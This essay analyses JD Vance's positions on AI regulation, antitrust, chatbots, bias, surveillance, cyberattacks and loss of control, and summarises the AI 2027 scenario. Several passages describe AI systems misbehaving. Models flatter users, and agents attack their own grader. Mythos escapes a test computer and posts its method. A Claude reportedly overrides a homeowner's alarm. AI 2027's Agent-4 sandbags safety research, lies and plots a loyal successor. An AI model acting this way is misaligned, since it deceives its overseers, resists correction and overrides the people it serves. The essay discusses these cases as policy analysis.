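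The proposed agreement on pace also deserves suspicion. Amodei writes in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is useful for safety, because companies are more likely to join if they don't lose their competitive position. But an agreement among competitors to slow down and keep their positions is also roughly a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) included the line "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." If Congress ever allows companies to agree on pace, it would be wise to have a public body set the terms and let newcomers in.

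Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement looks different, because it would hurt the leading company most. It would impose a compulsory wait before a much stronger model may help build its successor, and the companies behind could use those months to catch up. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Trump complained that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy", in a post that *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation* (sundance, 2026) reproduces alongside Vance's remarks. A rule can't both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them, so Trump and Vance can't both be right about the same rule.

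The fact that a rule would help the company asking for it is weak evidence that the rule is bad. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill. Its main rivals opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it hard for smaller brands to win customers. Anti-smoking groups also supported the bill, for their own reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that favor a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers because they profit from it and the Baptists because they believe in it.

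Yandle's idea also helps Vance. It shows that a sincere man can ask for a rule that happens to enrich his company, so Vance's concession about Amodei does not defeat his argument. But then Amodei's motives are irrelevant, and so is a phrase like "trojan horse", which implies that somebody is hiding something.

A company's request for regulation is poor evidence of its motive, because a company that feared its product and one seeking an advantage over its rivals would both make it. Suppose the fearful company would ask for rules nine times in ten and the other would ask six times in ten. A request would then be slightly better evidence of fear. These figures are made up and prove nothing about Anthropic, but they show why Vance needs a reason to think that companies seeking an advantage ask more often than fearful ones, which he has not given.

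Even if the government discounts what the companies ask for, it still has the warnings of people who do not profit from the rules. Coxon gave up his job. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. These people could all be wrong, but regulatory capture doesn't explain their warnings.

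Some of the strictest proposals also come from outside the industry. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) criticizes the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing, which AI companies would be unlikely to want.

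Several critics on the left share Vance's distrust of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and thinks Amodei already has too much power. Theirs is a better response to that distrust, because Congress can take advice from others if the companies' advice is self-serving.

 

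Vance also questions companies' motives only when they ask for regulation, though they have an interest in avoiding rules as well as in shaping them. The claim that regulation could kill the industry comes largely from people who invest in it, and Vance repeated it in Paris without asking who benefits from it.

### The Frankenstein charge

Vance's advice to stop building Frankenstein is a charge of inconsistency, since a person who thinks his product might cause a catastrophe can stop making it today without waiting for a law. The charge does not depend on anyone having a hidden motive.

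Vance's argument has some merit. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an opinion piece from 16 September, observed that nobody involved had named an upcoming model that the slowdown would delay. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The one step it took alone was to admit outside evaluators, which lets other people watch its work but does not slow it down.

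The companies answer that their rivals would build the technology anyway. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", or else deprives people of its benefits. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on, whereas Victor Frankenstein, in Mary Shelley's novel, had no competitors and could have prevented the monster by stopping his work.

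Vance can't easily dismiss this answer, because he uses the same reasoning about China. When reporters asked him about a pause, he said that the United States was in a long-term race with the Chinese and had to stay ahead. If a rival's determination to build AI is a good reason for a country to keep going, it also gives a company at least some reason to do so.

Vance could reply that a company stopping is different from the country stopping. If America stopped, China might take the lead, but if Anthropic stopped, other American companies would still be competing. So he could consistently want America to race while wanting anyone who fears his own laboratory's work to quit. But their quitting would do almost nothing about the danger Amodei described, because the work would pass to companies whose leaders worry less.

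When each company would slow down only if the others did, the usual remedy is a rule that binds them all. Vance told the companies not to ask the government for one. They might agree among themselves, but antitrust law may forbid that. Saunders noted that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but the House was voting that week on a different bill, about who pays for data centres' electricity equipment. Without a law or an agreement, each company can only withdraw on its own.

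Vance's other demand, that Anthropic give businesses the tools to defend themselves, is more practical. But a model that helps a company find security holes in its network can also help a thief find them, so someone has to decide who gets access. Anthropic, a private company, currently decides which other companies may protect themselves with its best product, and a politician who fears concentrated power has good reason to dislike that.

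### What the fear of a "hyper-monopolist" would call for

In 2026 Vance said that the biggest risk from AI was a "hyper-monopolist" that dominated the field and influenced the government, according to Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*, a brief summary of his remarks. He said that failing to use antitrust law against the large technology companies in the 2000s was a big mistake, and that the country must be willing to use it in this century. The same view led him to praise Khan in 2024, and it is close to Altman's warning about one company imposing its worldview.

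Antitrust enforcement is the obvious tool, and it could help early on. Officials could block mergers between AI companies, or stop a cloud-computing company from signing a promising developer to an exclusive contract. But it is slow against an existing monopoly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024, and in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. An AI company could go from promising to dominant in less time than that. American law also forbids only improper ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, so a company that won by having the best model might break no law.

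Someone who takes the fear seriously would therefore want rules that apply before a monopoly forms. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that AI models depend on data and cloud computing and reach people through search engines, browsers and app stores. They argue that Congress never properly regulated those markets and that a few companies came to dominate them. They propose a new expert agency, which might, for example, require a company that owns both data centres and AI models to rent computing power to its rivals on fair terms.

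The government would also need to know what models the companies have. A hyper-monopolist could keep its best model for itself and use it to design products, trade shares or lobby Congress, while the public saw only a weaker version. Reports on unreleased models would help to reveal this, as would the evaluators Amodei has proposed placing inside the companies.

Recursive self-improvement is also a reason for a speed limit. If AI does most of the work of building better AI, the company with the best model improves fastest, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. A compulsory wait would interrupt that growth. The speed limit, one of the proposals Sacks calls regulatory capture, might therefore do more than any lawsuit to prevent a hyper-monopolist.

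Vance's two remedies from 2024 both carry risks. Open-source models weaken a monopoly because anyone can use them, but an open model with Mythos's hacking skills would give those skills to every criminal who downloaded it. Breaking up large companies creates more competitors, but Amodei complains that commercial competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. A government could accept these risks, or reduce them by requiring the smaller companies to test their models too, but that requirement would be the kind of safety rule Vance has been warning about.

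Vance fears that a monopolist would influence the government, which it could do through campaign money and lobbying. AI companies already spend heavily on both. Leading the Future raised its first $100 million to oppose AI regulation, although Vance argues that AI companies want it.

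## The AI dangers Vance names and those he dismisses

Besides a monopoly over AI, the dangers Vance has described include chatbots that isolate young people, models with a political slant, surveillance, and criminals who use AI to break into computers. He has dismissed the danger of humans losing control of AI, at least as films portray it.

These dangers arise in different ways. A chatbot can harm a lonely teenager while working as designed. Bias and surveillance depend on who runs a system, and a cyberattack depends on who gets to use one. In a loss of control, the system does something nobody wanted. No single remedy covers all of these dangers. An age limit on companion chatbots, for example, would not stop a hacker from attacking a bank.

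### Chatbots and relationships

Vance discussed AI with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in Rome on 19 May 2025, just after meeting Pope Leo XIV, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Vance said that new technology usually makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that he worried more about AI's effects on nearly everything outside the economy.

Vance started with dating. He said young men and women were seeing less of each other, so fewer of them would marry and have children, and he put some of the blame on technology, including dating apps. He thought AI could make the problem worse, and that here it could be "profoundly dark and negative". A teenager who gets used to a chatbot built to hold his attention may find people disappointing, because they have wants and needs of their own.

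Vance spoke of millions of American teenagers talking to chatbots, and he was right about the scale. A Pew survey found that 64 percent of American adolescents used them and three in ten did so daily, according to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025). In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey described in the newsletter After Babel, nearly a third of teenagers said that chatting with an AI was at least as satisfying as talking to a person, including one in ten who found it more satisfying. The Washington Stand's *Who Is Counseling Our Children?* (2026), a commentary in a conservative Christian outlet, cites a JAMA Pediatrics study estimating that 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, and that almost two-thirds of them had never told anyone.

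These figures measure use, not harm. A shy fourteen-year-old might rehearse a hard conversation with a chatbot before having it with a friend, or might talk to the chatbot instead of the friend. Researchers would have to follow teenagers for years to learn which is more common. Chatbots also can't have started the decline in dating among American teenagers, which was well under way before ChatGPT came out in 2022. But Vance's fear is reasonable. Jason Nagata, a paediatrician who studies how adolescents use digital media, told OPB that young people are "still kind of guinea pigs" because nobody has yet worked out good practices for them.

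Vance returned to the subject in September 2026, in much stronger language, on the podcast of Bryce Crawford, a young Christian broadcaster. Crawford asked whether he had ever been in a room where he felt an evil presence. Vance mentioned his years as an investor in Silicon Valley and said that some AI companies gave off "really, really weird spiritual dark energy". As an example, he said that when a company retires a model, it holds a burial ceremony for it, and "the employees apparently will cry". Mitchell (2026), in *Vance Sees 'Really Weird, Dark Spiritual Energy' Around AI*, mentions alongside this account a funeral that fans held in 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. If Vance meant that event, he wrongly described a fan gathering as a company ceremony.

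His other, better example was a friend's wife who had used a chatbot as a marriage counsellor, until the couple realised that it was "the worst marital counselor ever" because it always told her she was right. Vance said this cuts out the part of the mind that responds to what other people want, and he called it "kind of satanic". The complaint makes sense without the theology, since a good counsellor sometimes tells a client that her husband has a point.

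AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, and they have a fairly good idea of its cause. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the training rewards flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too eager to please. Vance was describing a small case of an AI system doing what its training rewarded instead of what its developers intended. Many researchers think a much larger failure could begin the same way.

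He did not ask for a law against any of this, although his view of politics seems to permit one. In the 2025 interview he said Catholic social teaching had taught him that the market is a tool and "not the purpose of American politics", which is to help citizens live a good life. He used that principle to defend tariffs, and he said that American society had become too hostile to starting a family. These views, together with his belief that chatbots discourage marriage, give him a reason to regulate chatbots, at least for children.

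### Why Vance looks to the church

Vance told Douthat in 2025 that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership", at least on the full range of changes AI would bring, but he thought the church was. He repeated the point a year later in an interview with NBC News, quoted in *Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’* (2026). He said that if "we make it through this successfully", it will be largely because the pope and the church gave moral leadership. According to Zeale, a Catholic news site, he was thinking of how people will deal with one another, what skills workers will need, and how countries will fight wars.

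Looking to the church for moral leadership on AI is sensible in some ways. Few Americans would want a federal agency to decide what friendship or marriage is for, and a church can tell people to put down their phones without threatening to fine them. But only about one American in five is Catholic, and the church cannot inspect a model or order a company to fix it. Moral leadership might persuade an engineer to test a product more carefully, but it does little about a competitor who ignores it.

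Leo does not seem to think that moral leadership is enough either. He signed his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII signed one on workers' rights in the industrial age. *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is about how to protect people in the age of AI. Merchant, Rennan and Nawaz quote its central passage on policy in a segment for the American broadcaster PBS. Leo writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough. He asks for "robust legal frameworks", independent oversight, users who understand the technology, and politicians who do not shirk their duty. He adds that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few".

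Leo also writes that the pursuit of profit cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs. When he presented the text, he said AI "needs to be disarmed" and admitted he had picked a strong word to get attention. America Magazine (2026) reports that he wants "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare. But he is not asking anyone to give up the technology. In a passage that Political Wire (2026) reproduces from NBC's report, he describes restraint that does not stop progress and is an "exercise of responsible care for the human family". Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the presentation that no mechanism existed for sharing AI's gains with the rest of the world. In *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley*, DiResta, Hale and Patja (2026) discuss whether the letter is better read as an attack on centralised power than on technology.

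Vance called what he had read "very profound", but told NBC he had read only "bits and pieces". He liked the pope's choice of the name Leo and praised him for applying fixed principles to a changed world. His example was just war theory, the body of Catholic thought on when a war can be morally justified. He said new technology means "you have to update 'just war' doctrine".

That is a rather comfortable reading. Leo called the theory "outdated" partly because humanity now has better ways to settle conflicts, such as diplomacy, so his revision would let a government justify fewer wars. A month earlier Vance had invoked the same theory in connection with the administration's war in Iran, which Leo opposed. The two men do agree on what Vance told Air Force Academy graduates in 2026, as Lotz noted, that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines".

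Vance and Pope Leo are furthest apart on regulation. Six days before the encyclical came out, reporters asked Vance whether the government should create a mandatory review for new AI models. He answered that Trump "wants us to be pro-innovation" and wants to win the AI race against every other country, according to The Dialog's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*. He acknowledged that AI "does have some downsides", and said the administration had found the right balance between safety and innovation but would have to keep working on it. He also said he expected to agree with some of the pope's insights and perhaps not with others. Christopher Hale, who writes a newsletter about Leo, told PBS that the encyclical calls for the discussion of guardrails that Vance had dismissed in Paris.

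Vance has an answer to this, though he gave it when discussing other subjects. In Douthat's second interview with him, *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, from June 2026, he said that the pope's role is to preach the Gospel and offer opinions on how governments are doing, while his own is to apply moral principles and "balance competing interests". In an earlier Fox News interview, he said more bluntly that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave public policy to the president. A day after the Fox interview, he said that he welcomed Leo's comments even when he disagreed, according to PBS News.

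Catholics can accept a moral principle and differ over the law that best serves it. Vance could believe that AI must serve human dignity and still think a review of every new model would be slow, or that the wrong people would run it. But it is harder for him to present the church as the best guide to AI and then treat its main political advice, that governments should regulate AI, as outside its competence.

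### Political bias

Leo's worry about a few people determining the morality of AI sounds a lot like the charge Vance made on 1 December 2026 at Samford University, a Baptist-affiliated college in Alabama. He spoke to students there four weeks after his party's heavy defeat in the midterm elections. PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) notes that the defeat had put his political future in doubt. Fox News and many other outlets reported the speech, and Vance's office posted the passage about AI.

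Vance said that the people who build nearly all the leading models are "extremely secular" and hold very progressive political views, though he allowed that Elon Musk might be an exception. He said that without accountability to the American people, they would embed their worldview in every answer and filter what users see. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who worry about a robot taking their job in the future overlook the robot that is now "trying to take away our right to free speech".

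He had raised political bias before, in the Senate, in Paris and in a Fox News interview in early 2026. At Samford he added the claim about the developers' religion, which suited the audience, and said that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. He did not say whose house it was or what the owner had asked for. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a comparison of the news coverage, found that outlets repeated the story without further detail. So it is unclear whether Claude altered a working system against the owner's wishes or, much less alarmingly, left a feature out of some code it was writing.

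The general complaint has better support than the anecdote. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers that 24 models gave to political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the models leaned left.

Vance's explanation for the slant is weaker. Some AI executives are progressive, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political group in 2025. A model can also pick up a slant that no executive chose, from the text it learned from or from the people hired to rate its answers. The remedy depends on the cause. If executives are inserting their opinions, the public needs to see the instructions they give their models. If the slant comes from the training text, a company whose staff all voted for Trump could still produce a left-leaning chatbot, and it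 would have to test for the slant and correct it.

Vance's exception for Musk is the strangest part of his argument. In *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* (2026), the journalist Parker Molloy calls Musk "the one guy who's been caught doing it". In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That July, users found that a new version of Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. These episodes support Vance's fear that whoever controls a model can put their own politics into its answers.

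To remedy this danger, Vance wanted Congress to write protections for free speech in the age of AI. Otherwise, he said, the next Democratic president would preside over "the worst censorship problem in 250 years of American history", as Semblen reports. This shifts the threat from the companies to the government, and each threat would suit a different law. Congress could forbid officials to pressure AI companies to suppress lawful opinions, which would fit easily with the First Amendment because that amendment restrains the government. A law requiring companies' models to give particular political answers would make the government a censor, the same difficulty Vance ran into in Paris when he promised to "ensure" unbiased AI.

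A law requiring companies to publish the instructions and principles they give their models would avoid most of that trouble. Users could then judge the slant for themselves. It would also be a fairly light regulation of frontier AI companies.

### Surveillance

Vance named surveillance as a danger of AI in the same early 2026 interview with Fox News. In Paris he had treated it mainly as something authoritarian states do with cameras and telecoms equipment they sell abroad.

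AI makes surveillance more dangerous because it removes the need for staff to review what is collected. A city may have ten thousand cameras, but until recently somebody had to watch the footage, so most of it went unseen. A model can analyze all of it, match faces to names, scan the same people's messages, and list everyone who attended a protest and whom they phoned afterwards. A democratic government can do this as easily as an authoritarian one. American agencies can also buy some personal data, such as phone location records, from data brokers without a warrant.

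At the briefing in May 2026, Vance said the administration wanted to protect "people's data" and "people's privacy". He did not say how, and the United States has no general federal privacy law.

His own government gave him an occasion to be more specific in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a human decision. The White House later blacklisted the company from government contracts, as Hale recalled in his interview with Merchant and colleagues. The Pentagon said that it had no plans to do either, and that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does. That is a respectable position, and Vance, who dislikes the power of AI companies, might well share it. But someone who holds it and also fears AI surveillance would need Congress to set those limits.

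### Attacks using AI

Vance has been most consistent about the danger of cyberattacks. In the May 2025 interview he said people might soon wake up with "no cybersecurity" and bank accounts that were no longer safe. He also imagined AI-run interference in space that would cripple communications. These warnings may have sounded exaggerated before Anthropic had Mythos, less than a year later. In April 2026 Vance took part in a call about Mythos.

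On 29 September 2026, after meeting technology executives at the White House, Vance called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far. He said that some models had a remarkable ability to help hackers, and that "they've been trained this way", according to IANS. The remark about training is misleading. Anthropic said that it had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. If that is right, leaving hacking out of the training isn't enough to avoid the danger, and developers have to test each new model to find out what it has learned to do.

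Vance's main remedy was defence. "The best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense", he said, and he thought that the companies exposed to attack were well placed to build the tools. In the long run he may be right, because a software company can use a model to find and fix the holes in its code before release, when attackers have not yet seen it. In the meantime, though, an attacker needs only one hole, and while a bank can patch its systems in days, a rural hospital may be running software that nobody has updated for years.

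He also wanted to rely on competition and on existing product liability law, under which people can sue a company whose defective product injures them. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, and if that failed, the government could "build it out from there". He warned that a massive new regulatory regime might make matters worse, but accepted that regulations "can actually make us safer" if they are careful and deliberate.

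Liability suits some of the dangers Vance names better than others. It has already done something to protect children. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked with one for months, killed himself. A federal judge let her product liability claim go ahead in May 2025, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. Companies that expect such suits have a reason to build safer chatbots.

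Holding developers liable is harder with cyberattacks. The victim often can't tell which model the attacker used, and the developer will blame the criminal. The damage from a very large attack could also exceed what the developer is able to pay. Above all, courts act after the harm is done. Vance's plan to try the old tools first and add to them later makes good sense for mistakes that people can recover from.

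### Skynet and loss of control

In the same remarks Vance complained of "doomerism". He said many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet. They imagine terminators seizing the nuclear weapons and robots killing people, which he said is "just not gonna happen."

Vance gave no reason for his prediction about the film, but it is probably sound. Robots in 2026 were nowhere near capable of forming an army. The nuclear powers have good reason to keep AI out of their launch decisions, and in November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

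Researchers who worry about loss of control mostly have in mind a problem that could arise from ordinary training. A company trains a system to carry out long tasks and scores the results. The training rewards whatever earns a high score, which may include cheating, just as the ratings of chatbots reward flattery. The system becomes good at planning, and for almost any task, a plan works better if nobody interrupts it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that cannot fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. A capable enough system might therefore hide what it is doing or copy itself to other computers to finish its task. It would not need to hate anyone or be conscious. Nor would it need a body, since it could work through the networks that already run banks, power grids and companies.

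The Terminator films contain a trace of this, since Skynet attacks when its operators try to turn it off. Vance dismissed the missiles and the robots but did not address the attempted shutdown.

Some of the steps in the researchers' account have already happened on a small scale. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked computers without orders and targeted their own grader. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a researcher had told an early version of Mythos to break out of a restricted test computer. It did so, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

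In both cases people found out what had happened and could still stop the systems, so neither was a loss of control. In the Mythos case, the model had been told to escape. The cases are evidence that models will go beyond their instructions, including by breaking into things, but not that a model could keep going against determined opposition. The researchers disagree widely on that question. If Vance meant "that's actually not gonna happen" to cover the researchers' claim as well as the film, he was much more confident than the evidence allows.

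Vance may not have ruled out a loss of control when he dismissed Skynet. Straight afterwards, he said people building AI tools might not be careful about making "products that actually work, that don't hurt people". Most researchers expect a loss of control to begin with carelessness. Vance and the researchers differ over how bad the result could be, and whether a lawsuit afterwards would be any use.

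Cyberattacks and loss of control are also more closely related than Vance suggests. A model that can break into a bank's network for a criminal has the skills to do so without being told to. Whether it would depends on what it learned in training, which better network security doesn't change. Cyber defence would help against both dangers, but it would help less if the bank were already using the model inside its network.

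Vance's own story about Claude illustrates the same point. If it happened as he told it, an AI system changed a man's burglar alarm in a way the man did not want. Vance presented this as political bias, and it may have been, but it would also be a case of a machine overriding its owner. At Samford he said that the question to ask is not what these machines can do, "but who do they answer to?" He was asking which people they answer to. Researchers worried about loss of control ask the same question, but they fear that the machines could answer to nobody.

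His other remarks are less certain than the one about Skynet. He said "if we make it through this successfully," which implies that we might not. Earlier, in May 2025, he told Douthat he had read *AI 2027*, and when Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know.

The table sets out the five dangers with the remedy Vance attached to each.

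| Danger | What Vance said | Remedy he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to relationships and children | Teenagers may come to prefer chatbots to people (New York Times, May 2025); a chatbot that always agrees is a terrible marriage counsellor (Bryce Crawford's podcast, September 2026) | Moral leadership from the church |
| Political bias | Developers will embed their worldview in every answer (Samford University, December 2026) | Free-speech protections passed by Congress |
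| Surveillance | Named as a danger of AI (Fox News, early 2026) | A general promise to protect data and privacy (White House briefing, May 2026) |
| Attacks using AI | There may soon be "no cybersecurity" (New York Times, May 2025); hacking is the most obvious bad use of frontier models (White House, September 2026) | Better cyber defence, competition and product liability, with careful rules later if these fail |
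| Loss of control | A Skynet takeover is "just not gonna happen" (White House, September 2026) | Developers who take responsibility for their products; humans, not machines, making life-and-death decisions |

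## AI 2027, China and the question of a pause

Vance told Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which he referred to only as "the paper of the guy that you had on". The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), which came out four days before Vance and Douthat met in Rome. Vance had not listened to that interview, but Douthat assured him that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist.

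The plot of *AI 2027* depends on whether the American government stops when its best AI seems to be getting out of control, and Douthat then asked Vance whether it would.

### How the scenario goes

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of *AI 2027* month by month. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they admit that much of it is guesswork. They invented a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real companies.

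OpenBrain focuses on AI that is good at AI research. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps the company improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it but keeps using it for research. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

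In AI 2027, China starts with about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power and models six months behind OpenBrain's. The Chinese government combines the country's AI companies into one project, and in February 2027 China steals the files that make up Agent-2. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. After that, anyone in Washington who wants to slow AI development has to explain how the United States would stay ahead.

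Agent-4 is misaligned, which means its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas, so elsewhere the training rewarded answers that merely looked honest. Agent-4 is designing its own successor for OpenBrain and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain catches it through two odd results. When Agent-3, the older model, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research. Noise should make them worse, so the improvement suggests they had been using part of their ability to do the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect a lot of reasoning about deception and takeover, some of it during unrelated tasks.

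The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until it understands what is going on. But the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause by OpenBrain alone "could hand the AI lead to China". Then somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings, one for each decision.

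### The two endings, and a vice president

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the problem without solving it. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which soon makes itself indispensable to officials and generals. In November 2027 the Chinese leader, frightened by his own safety experts, offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president not to stop while he is winning. In 2029 the two countries sign a deal to replace both their AIs with a jointly designed successor, but the AIs design it themselves, and it serves them. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

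In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies share their memories, then puts the same questions to isolated copies and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that has to reason in plain English so that people can read its plans. Safer-1 makes research go 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The president protects the American lead by closing the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. Later versions of Safer are superintelligent and, as far as anyone can tell, do what people want.

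In the better ending of "AI 2027", America slows down without waiting for China to agree. It can risk this because it has about five times DeepCent's computing power.

In AI 2027, a vice president appears only in the slowdown ending, and is unnamed. In March 2028 the vice president is running for president, and most voters want AI to stop. The candidate campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence, rather than on the administration's record of pushing AI forward, and wins in November. The committee makes the decision to slow down without the vice president. Still, a real vice president who may run in 2028 could hardly miss the suggestion that a record of caution on AI wins votes.

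The slowdown ending isn't a recommendation, as the title of the report's appendix on it makes clear. The authors told Lawfare, a site on law and national security, that nobody controls the AIs in the race ending, while a committee of chief executives and officials, including the president, controls them in the slowdown ending. That is unlikely to reassure someone like Vance, who fears a company having too much power over the government.

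### What Vance said about a pause

The transcript in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117* shows that the exchange was short. Douthat set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario" and described a milder one, in which "A.I. seems to be getting out of control in some way". He asked whether the US government was capable "of taking a pause". He had started to add something about "the arms race component" when Vance began to speak.

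"I don't know," Vance said. "That's a good question." He cited the arms race as a reason for his uncertainty. If America stopped, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" And would "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?" He then changed the subject to what the pope could do.

Douthat had asked what the government was able to do, but Vance answered with a reason to fear what might happen if the United States paused alone. He did not say what he would want if China paused as well, so his answer does not commit him to supporting a joint pause.

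People who say that Vance is open to a joint pause are inferring it. Mowshowitz did so carefully, writing that Vance "seems open to" getting China to follow along. He summed up the position as "I'd do it if it was needed and China did it too", which is his paraphrase, not a quotation from Vance. He called this an opening bid and said it was much better than he had expected. Repeating the paraphrase without the "seems" would attribute to Vance a policy he never announced.

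The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* overstated Vance's answer in the other direction. It reported that he had described AI development as an "arms race" with China and had said that a pause might leave America enslaved. Vance did use those words, but Douthat had brought up the arms race in the question Vance was answering. The article also left out Vance's "I don't know" and presented his own question as a warning.

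There is little later evidence of what he meant. When Douthat interviewed Vance again in June 2026, they talked about Iran, faith and the pope, and neither mentioned AI. When asked about a pause in September 2026, Vance brought up the race with China and mocked the AI companies' proposal, which included coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as their actions could be verified. That is fairly close to the deal his question in Rome seemed to call for, so his scorn is evidence that he doesn't want one, but it is weak evidence because he was mainly attacking the companies.

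### What he took from the scenario

In an online debate among people who follow AI safety, one critic of *AI 2027* took Vance's answer as proof that the scenario had backfired. The critic argued that its spies, stolen files and threats over Taiwan are so exciting that readers come away with a story about beating China. The critic also pointed out that only an American AI ever turns out to be safe in the story, so a reader could conclude that making AI safe and making America win are the same job. The critic thought politicians offered a choice between pausing and staying ahead of China would always choose to stay ahead.

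Another participant thought Vance's answer was a remarkable success for a single piece of writing. For more than a decade, American officials have treated every new technology as a contest with China, and their usual response is to go faster. Vance did not dismiss the question about AI escaping control. He raised the practical problem of whether China would stop too, which is the first thing a serious supporter of a pause has to address.

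The critic is right about the tone of *AI 2027* but probably wrong about its effect on Vance, who was already worried about China. In Paris, nearly two months before the scenario came out, he had warned other governments about technology from authoritarian states. The scenario may have made that fear more vivid, since his worry about pausing alone is very close to the one OpenBrain's leaders have in September 2027.

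Vance seems to have taken much less from the Chinese side of the plot. In August 2027, Chinese diplomats approach the Americans about arms control, without success. China then wants a mutual slowdown in both endings. Vance's question was "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" In the race ending, China begs for one and the American president refuses. Vance may have found that part unconvincing, or he may not have read that far. The scenario doesn't support the assumption that China would carry on regardless, though he could reasonably object that novelists can make foreign leaders do anything.

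*AI 2027* also doesn't support Vance's picture of what losing would be like. Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." only if the Chinese government controlled its AI. In the scenario it doesn't, because DeepCent's systems have the same fault as OpenBrain's, so China would not be in charge even if it won the race.

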